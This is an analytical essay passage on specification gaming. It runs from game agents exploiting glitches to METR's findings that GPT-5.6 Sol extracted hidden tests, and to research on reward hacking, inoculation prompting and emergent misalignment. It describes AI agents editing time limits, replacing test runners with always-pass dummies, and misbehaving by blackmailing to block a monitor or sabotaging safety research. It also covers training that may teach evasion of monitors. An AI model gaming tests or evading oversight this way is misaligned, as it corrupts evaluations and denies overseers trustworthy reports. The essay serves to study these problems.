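If an agent finds strategies close to its starting point, then human knowledge should change which strategies it finds by moving that starting point. DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known example. AlphaGo learned first from the games of human experts and then by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, had only the rules and started from random play.

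In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero discovered all the standard human corner openings over 40 days of training. It later dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. DeepMind also reported that AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly late in learning to handle ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, although human beginners learn about them very early. A ladder produces a gain only at the end, so it should be hard to learn from scratch.

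AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but it didn't develop anything like the boat-racing agent's circling in a lagoon. Its reward was for winning, so the strange strategies it found were just good Go. AlphaGo did learn from human examples, but they didn't confine it to human habits, since it still played Move 37. The two programs also differ in other ways, so one can't attribute every difference in their play to the human games.

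Meta's Diplodocus, unlike Cicero, plays a version of Diplomacy in which the players can't talk. Its training kept it close to human play by a method called human-regularised reinforcement learning. In simplified form, the agent maximises

average reward − λ × distance from human play

The distance compares the agent's choices with those of a model trained to imitate people, and λ sets how much the difference counts. For a single decision, the best policy under this rule chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

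h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where h(a) is how often people would choose the action and Q(a) is the reward it leads to. Suppose people choose an ordinary move half the time and a strange one once in a thousand. The agent will choose the strange move as often as the ordinary one only if it is worth about 6.2λ more, because the natural logarithm of 500 is about 6.2. If people never make a certain move, h(a) is zero and the agent won't make it either, however much it pays. If h(a) is the same for every action, the human model has no influence.

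Diplodocus still found strategies that experienced players avoid. Zijlstra, the expert who helped develop Cicero, also played against Diplodocus and recalls that it treated Germany, traditionally an army power, as a naval one, although this left Germany's western border weak. In one game as England, it abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units, then fought its way back and finished in a very strong position. In another, it won Zijlstra's trust with a series of tactically pointless supporting moves and then launched a crippling attack.

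Zijlstra has adopted some of these ideas, but he still finds the full German opening uncomfortable because he hates the thought of throwing away a good game. Dharna and colleagues suggest that people guard against the worst case while the agent maximises its average result. This fits Zijlstra's account, though that account is one player's recollection. These strategies were all legal attempts to win. An agent kept close to human play can evidently still surprise people, as long as the surprising strategy improves its results enough.

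### A click in the recipe book

OpenAI's Minecraft agents are a closer test of whether human knowledge prevents exploits, because the researchers started from two models. According to Dharna and colleagues, one had learned to imitate people from a huge collection of online videos. The other's training had focused on the first few minutes of human games, when players gather wood and make simple tools. The researchers then trained both with rewards for obtaining items on the way to harder goals.

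The first model found a glitch in the game's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item there and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory without using up any materials. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it. The agent got its reward for a crafting table that didn't work, so it never made the tools that require one.

The second model didn't do this. The researchers thought this was because it had a stronger habit of making things properly. Once an agent can make real tools, it can mine for more valuable items, and a useless table is worth much less in comparison. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits how learning works, since the second model started closer to the intended strategy.

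Human knowledge probably also helped the first model find the glitch. A Minecraft player can choose from hundreds of combinations of keys and mouse movements at any moment, so an agent acting at random would rarely open the recipe book and select something. The model that imitated people did this routinely, and one badly timed click could then trigger the glitch.

In a NetHack experiment, Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgments of what looks like progress to build an additional reward for a learning agent. The agent had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It succeeded in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts, but usually without leaving the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold there, killed it and ate it. This made the agent's character hallucinate, so that nearby monsters kept changing their appearance. Eventually one looked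 like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success.

None of the earlier algorithms tested on this task had found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that the reward based on the language model had made their agent better at exploring, so that it reached rarer parts of the game. That reward encoded knowledge about making progress in NetHack, and the agent trained with it found a more elaborate exploit than agents without such knowledge had.

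### Exploits that require reading the code

Language-model agents can also find exploits that random play would almost never reach. Suppose an exploit requires a 20-character command, and each character could be any of the 95 that a standard keyboard can type. Random typing would produce the command about once in 3.6 × 10³⁹ attempts. A language model might write it on the first attempt, because its training text contains many similar commands.

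Two cases from outside games show how much such exploits draw on knowledge of software. FunSearch, a DeepMind system, uses a language model to write programs, then runs them to test how well they solve a mathematical problem. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that its programs had guessed at commands in software libraries from their names. They had also found the correct answer in the computer's memory and replaced it with one that was easier to reach. When an experiment hit a two-hour limit, The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, edited the code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment run faster.

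The language-model agents that rewrote the stored chessboard or read the hidden Wordle answer didn't need millions of games to learn that a file might contain the answer. But an agent that plays only a few games is unlikely to discover by accident that a ramp pushed into a corner at a certain angle goes through the wall. It would have to read the physics code or already know of a similar bug.

People who hunt for glitches try strange things in a game thousands of times, but they also examine its code and watch how its memory changes as they play. In 2016, a player known as SethBling used only the controller to write a small version of the game Flappy Bird into a running copy of Super Mario World. He moved Mario to exact positions so that the numbers recording those positions would serve as program instructions. The instructions took up a few hundred bytes, each with 256 possible values. Random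 choices would get even ten of those bytes right only about once in 10²⁴ attempts, and none of the positions would have earned him anything by itself. SethBling could do it because other enthusiasts had worked out how the game uses its memory, and because he knew before he started what the sequence would produce.

SethBling had an explanation of why his steps would work before he took them, so he went through a long series of them without reward. The from-scratch agent in Q\*bert, by contrast, found its bug by stumbling on a large reward, and it never had any explanation of why the reward came.

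### Knowing what a box is for

Knowledge can also make a solution harder to find. When people know an object's usual purpose, they can have difficulty seeing a new use for it, which psychologists call "functional fixedness". Karl Duncker studied this in the first half of the twentieth century by asking people to fix a candle to a door and giving them tacks and several small boxes. The solution is to tack a box to the door as a shelf. People found this more easily when the boxes were empty than when they held the materials, since a full box looks like a container.

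Young children may be less affected. In 2000, Tim German and Margaret Defeyter reported that seeing a box hold things made six- and seven-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, slower to use it as a platform. The older children presumably had a firmer idea of what a box was for.

Something similar probably happened to the players who went straight to the princess in Dubey and colleagues' game and missed the hidden rewards. It might also explain why Baker and colleagues didn't foresee box surfing. They knew how boxes and feet work and thought of the ramp as the seekers' only way in.

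A system that learns from scratch starts without such fixed ideas but soon acquires its own. The agents in Invest kept running to their corner because they had been there when the money arrived, and they never learned that they could stay beside the banker. A person can be told that a box might make a good shelf, but Bontrager and colleagues' agents could have changed their habit only through further training.

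### More exploits, or different ones?

The Minecraft result gives some support to the idea that agents exploit games because they know so little, and that they would stop if they knew more. The model with the more relevant human habits avoided the glitch.

Missing knowledge seems to change which exploits a system finds. Systems with more knowledge also find exploits, such as the yellow mold and the edited chessboard, and the people who found the deepest glitches in old video games knew those games better than almost anyone. An agent that starts from nothing finds exploits near random play, plus some that it can build up to through rewarded steps, as the seekers did. An agent that starts from human knowledge can pass over many of these because it has better things to try, and it can reach others that depend on knowing how a recipe book or a file system works.

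It is still unknown whether a system with less knowledge finds more or fewer exploits in total, because none of these experiments gave many agents different amounts of knowledge in the same game and counted their exploits. The total would also depend on how long each agent trained and how far the game's score departed from the game's purpose. In Go, the score hardly departs from the purpose at all.

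For someone designing a game as a test, the difference in the kinds of exploits found matters more than the total number. The NetHack task seemed sound while the agents attempting it rarely met a yellow mold. Millions of attempts by systems learning from scratch may fail to reveal an exploit that a better-informed player would find quickly.

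## What depends on calling a strategy cheating

Two people can agree about everything the CoastRunners boat did and lacked and still disagree about whether it cheated. They are only arguing about a word unless something else depends on the answer. People who test and train AI systems make decisions that seem to depend on whether a system cheated, so we can ask what would change if they stopped using the word "cheating".

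### Eleven hours or 270

METR estimates how long a task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives each model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then calculates the "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ only in how they treat runs in which the model cheated:

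| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

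An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts tasks of three lengths, 20 times each. The last three columns give its success rate under each treatment of the cheating runs.

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures | Count as failures | Discard | Count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 | 0 | 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
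| 8 hours | 10 | 4 | 6 | 50% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 64 hours | 3 | 12 | 5 | 15% | 37.5% | 75% |

Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a horizon of 8 hours. Discarding them puts it between 8 and 64 hours, or about 23 hours if we interpolate on a logarithmic scale. If they count as successes, the success rate never falls to 50 percent, so the horizon is beyond the longest task and we can only guess how far. The estimates differ so much because most of the cheating happened on the long tasks, which determine where the success rate drops to half.

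Discarding the cheating runs is neutral only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. Roth and colleagues found that most of the models they tested took more shortcuts as games got harder. If Sol did the same, discarding its cheating runs removed many attempts that would otherwise have failed, which inflates the estimate. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

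Counting cheating as failure has the opposite problem, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. The figure is still useful to someone who wants to know how often Sol will do a task as asked. Counting cheating as success mostly measures how easily Sol can get past the scoring software. METR relied partly on other benchmark results in concluding that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

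### What METR counted

METR defined cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR doesn't explain in the 2026 report how it found these runs. When it tested o3 in 2025, it looked for suspiciously high scores on one set of tasks and had another language model read the transcripts from a second set, where scores were capped. People then reviewed the runs either method flagged. METR compared the two methods on runs by an older Claude model. Both found the same two cases of cheating, but the score check missed two others and the language model missed one.

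If the reviewers in the invented example missed two of the cheating runs on the 8-hour tasks and four on the 64-hour tasks, those runs would count as honest successes, and the horizon under METR's usual rule would rise from 8 hours to about 18.

In 2025, METR also asked the language model to estimate how likely it was that the agent had cheated intentionally. The 2026 definition doesn't mention intention or knowledge. By that definition, the Q\*bert agent that scored nearly a million points through a bug would also have cheated, and anyone comparing its score with a person's would have to decide what to do about those points. METR could replace "cheating" with "invalid run" and get the same three estimates.

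What a system knows matters more when its testers decide what to do next. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so it could reword the instructions and test Sol again. This might well help, since a two-word reminder greatly reduced some models' cheating in CheatBench. The Q\*bert agent can't read instructions, so its testers would have to fix the bug or change how the game rewards it.

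### Permission to exploit

In November 2025, Anthropic reported experiments on whether a model that learns to exploit tests also starts behaving badly elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the design. Anthropic's researchers told a language model about possible exploits, either in its prompt or through invented documents added to its training text. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked. Models that learned to use the exploits also misbehaved on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging AI safety research in some cases. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

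Anthropic then added a sentence to the training prompt that presented the exploits as acceptable. The models still learned to use them, but the bad behaviour did not spread to other situations. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

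Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described two exploits, one of which was ending the program before any test could run. In the inoculated runs, the prompt also included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case."

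Jose and Stastny then looked for misbehaviour outside programming. In one scenario, the model could blackmail someone to block a system that would monitor it. In another, it could gain influence by falsely claiming that a colleague had broken the law. They averaged these two results with eight ratings from simulated conversations, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour. The five models that learned to exploit the tests without the extra sentence scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to exploit anything.

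Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the same attitude in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. One document retells the story of the boat that circled for points. After this training, the model described reward hacking favourably and continued to do so when challenged. But once it learned to exploit tests, it behaved worse than the models not trained on the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55.

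A model's stated opinion of exploits doesn't reliably predict how learning them will affect it. Jose and Stastny suspect that the model's original training text had already linked reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that the documents were too few to break this link and might even have strengthened it. In a separate test, they used documents to create a new link between reward hacking and a style of moral reasoning, which did influence what the model learned later. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, so larger-scale training might give a different result.

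### Results that don't fit

Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with four open models. The models readily learned to exploit tests, but the bad behaviour spread inconsistently. The researchers also trained one small model with six prompts and found no clear benefit from permission. On two of the tests, the worst behaviour came from models given inoculation prompts. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's result, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and used a training setting that they later suspected of limiting the spread.

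In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of exploitable programming tasks without telling the models about the exploits. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before exploiting a task, yet neither model behaved noticeably worse on tests unrelated to seeking reward.

Yudelson and Ivanov then told a model during training that reward hacking was evil and that it must never do it. If learning to do things it considers wrong makes a model generally worse, this prohibition should have caused more bad behaviour elsewhere. The model briefly cheated less, then cheated as before, and its behaviour on the other tests hardly changed. It never mentioned the prohibition in the transcripts the researchers read.

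They suggest that the models learned a set of tricks without acquiring a general disposition. Both models became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on examples of bad behaviour, but writing "let's cheat" was evidently not enough to cause this.

Inoculation may only hide the problem even when it appears to work. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The trained model seemed well behaved without that prompt. But some harmless prompts, such as one telling it to seek the truth, triggered bad behaviour that they didn't trigger in a model without this training.

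In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. They then tested the model on other questions under the same prompt. About 22 percent of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on another model's answers, and about 12 percent if it had trained on its own. Prompts that only resembled the original had no such effect on the model trained on its own answers. This is somewhat encouraging for Anthropic's method, because reinforcement learning normally trains a model on its own output.

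### Why the boat can't be inoculated

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the extra sentence works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising to the model. In ordinary training on examples, the push on the score of the next correct word is

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose it gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without instructions and 0.9 after the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." The prompt reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.1, so training has less reason to make the model speak Spanish in general. In an experiment like this, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. With the prompt about Spanish present during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

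The explanation depends on the model already understanding the prompt. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, a prompt that described the errors reduced the spread of bad behaviour. A similar prompt that left out the errors did not, and neither did a meaningless string. They also taught a model that Alice writes in capitals and Bob speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on these invented facts worked only after the model had learned them.

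The meaning of an inoculation prompt may not account for its whole effect. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that an arbitrary fixed prompt can also keep a habit from appearing later, because the model learns to show the habit only when that prompt is present.

English wording such as "cheating" isn't essential either, as long as the model has learned the concept. Africa and Holmes added a new symbol to a model's vocabulary and taught it what the symbol meant, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted behaviour. Labelling examples of reward hacking with the symbol during training worked about as well as labelling them with an English description. In one model, later reward hacking fell from 78 to 15 on a 100-point scale with the symbol and to 17 with the English description, though both methods also mixed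 in examples of good behaviour.

Suppose the boat's designers put a green square in the corner of the screen during training to mean that circling was acceptable. The network might learn to depend on the square and circle less when it disappeared, much as Riché and Warncke's models depended on their fixed prompt. But a red square meant to forbid circling would work just as well, because the network has never learned what either colour means. It has also never learned to write emails or do safety research, so it has no other behaviour for a bad lesson to spread to, and nothing that connects circling with blackmail.

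Inoculation can work without permission. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" doesn't permit anything, but it also reduces the spread. A prompt that gives permission removes one of the conditions for human cheating, since the rule is no longer in force. Tan and colleagues' explanation accounts for both prompts, because each makes the bad behaviour more likely before training begins. The effect therefore requires a system that connects exploits with a wider idea of bad conduct, but it doesn't show that the system felt bound by a rule and was then excused from it.

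### Who should fix it

"Cheating" directs attention to the player, while "misspecified reward" directs it to whoever designed the task. It is easy to hold the designers responsible for the boat's behaviour, because OpenAI's researchers chose the score as the reward and only they could change it. Such failures are also foreseeable. Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour "commonplace in modern AI" and say developers need to anticipate it. A developer who expects most reward functions to have loopholes has little basis for treating an agent's use of one as misconduct.

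The designer is often the right person to make the repair, even when a language model is involved. In 2025, METR suggested that developers who catch a model exploiting a scoring function in training should patch the function rather than punish the model. Punishment makes detected exploits less rewarding, but undetected ones still earn reward, so training may produce a model that is better at evading the monitor. This can happen even when a system doesn't know it is being observed, as it did with the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object.

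But patching a task fixes only the exploits people have found. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. After training, their models also exploited unfamiliar tasks, including Palisade's chess test. People who use such a model will keep giving it new tasks with different loopholes, and most of them don't have METR's time or expertise. This is a good reason to change the model, whether or not it deserves blame.

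For the boat, the same researchers chose the reward and trained the agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR ran the tests and OpenAI trained the model. Saying that the tests were badly specified directs attention to METR, while saying that Sol cheated directs it to Sol, and so to OpenAI. The word "cheating" can therefore put more responsibility on a developer, just as blaming a crash on a car's brakes puts responsibility on the manufacturer. It becomes an excuse only if people blame the model without asking how it came to behave that way.

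The StarCraft designers could check their fix by seeing whether the agents still left the battle. If Sol's successor appears to cheat less, OpenAI can't be as confident that it has fixed the problem. METR found Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed it and shared information about it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to evade detection. A lower cheating rate would be good news only if there were some independent evidence that the monitoring still worked.

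### Useful warnings and false descriptions

"The boat cheated" might be useful even if it isn't literally true, just as the rule to treat every gun as loaded leads people to act safely even though many guns aren't loaded. A reader who sees it learns not to take the high score as evidence of good racing, and learns this faster than from an explanation of reward functions.

The gun rule is harmless because everyone knows it isn't a description and because it errs only on the side of safety. Neither is true of "the boat cheated". A reader may reasonably take it to mean that the boat knew it was supposed to race, the kind of inference McDermott warned about when programmers named routines after mental abilities. Someone who believed this might try to fix the problem with clearer instructions, which would do nothing. They might also trust the next agent because it had no motive to cheat, which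 could be a serious mistake, since an agent needs no motive to find a loophole.

Avoiding the word "cheating" can mislead too. If a developer attributes o3's exploits only to a faulty scoring function, readers may not learn that o3 could often say its behaviour went against what the user wanted, and that it frequently carried on after instructions to stop. This omission makes it look as if better tests would solve the problem.

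A false description can therefore warn readers, but only those who already know which part to ignore. For other readers, "the boat scored points without racing" is better because it gives the same warning and is true.
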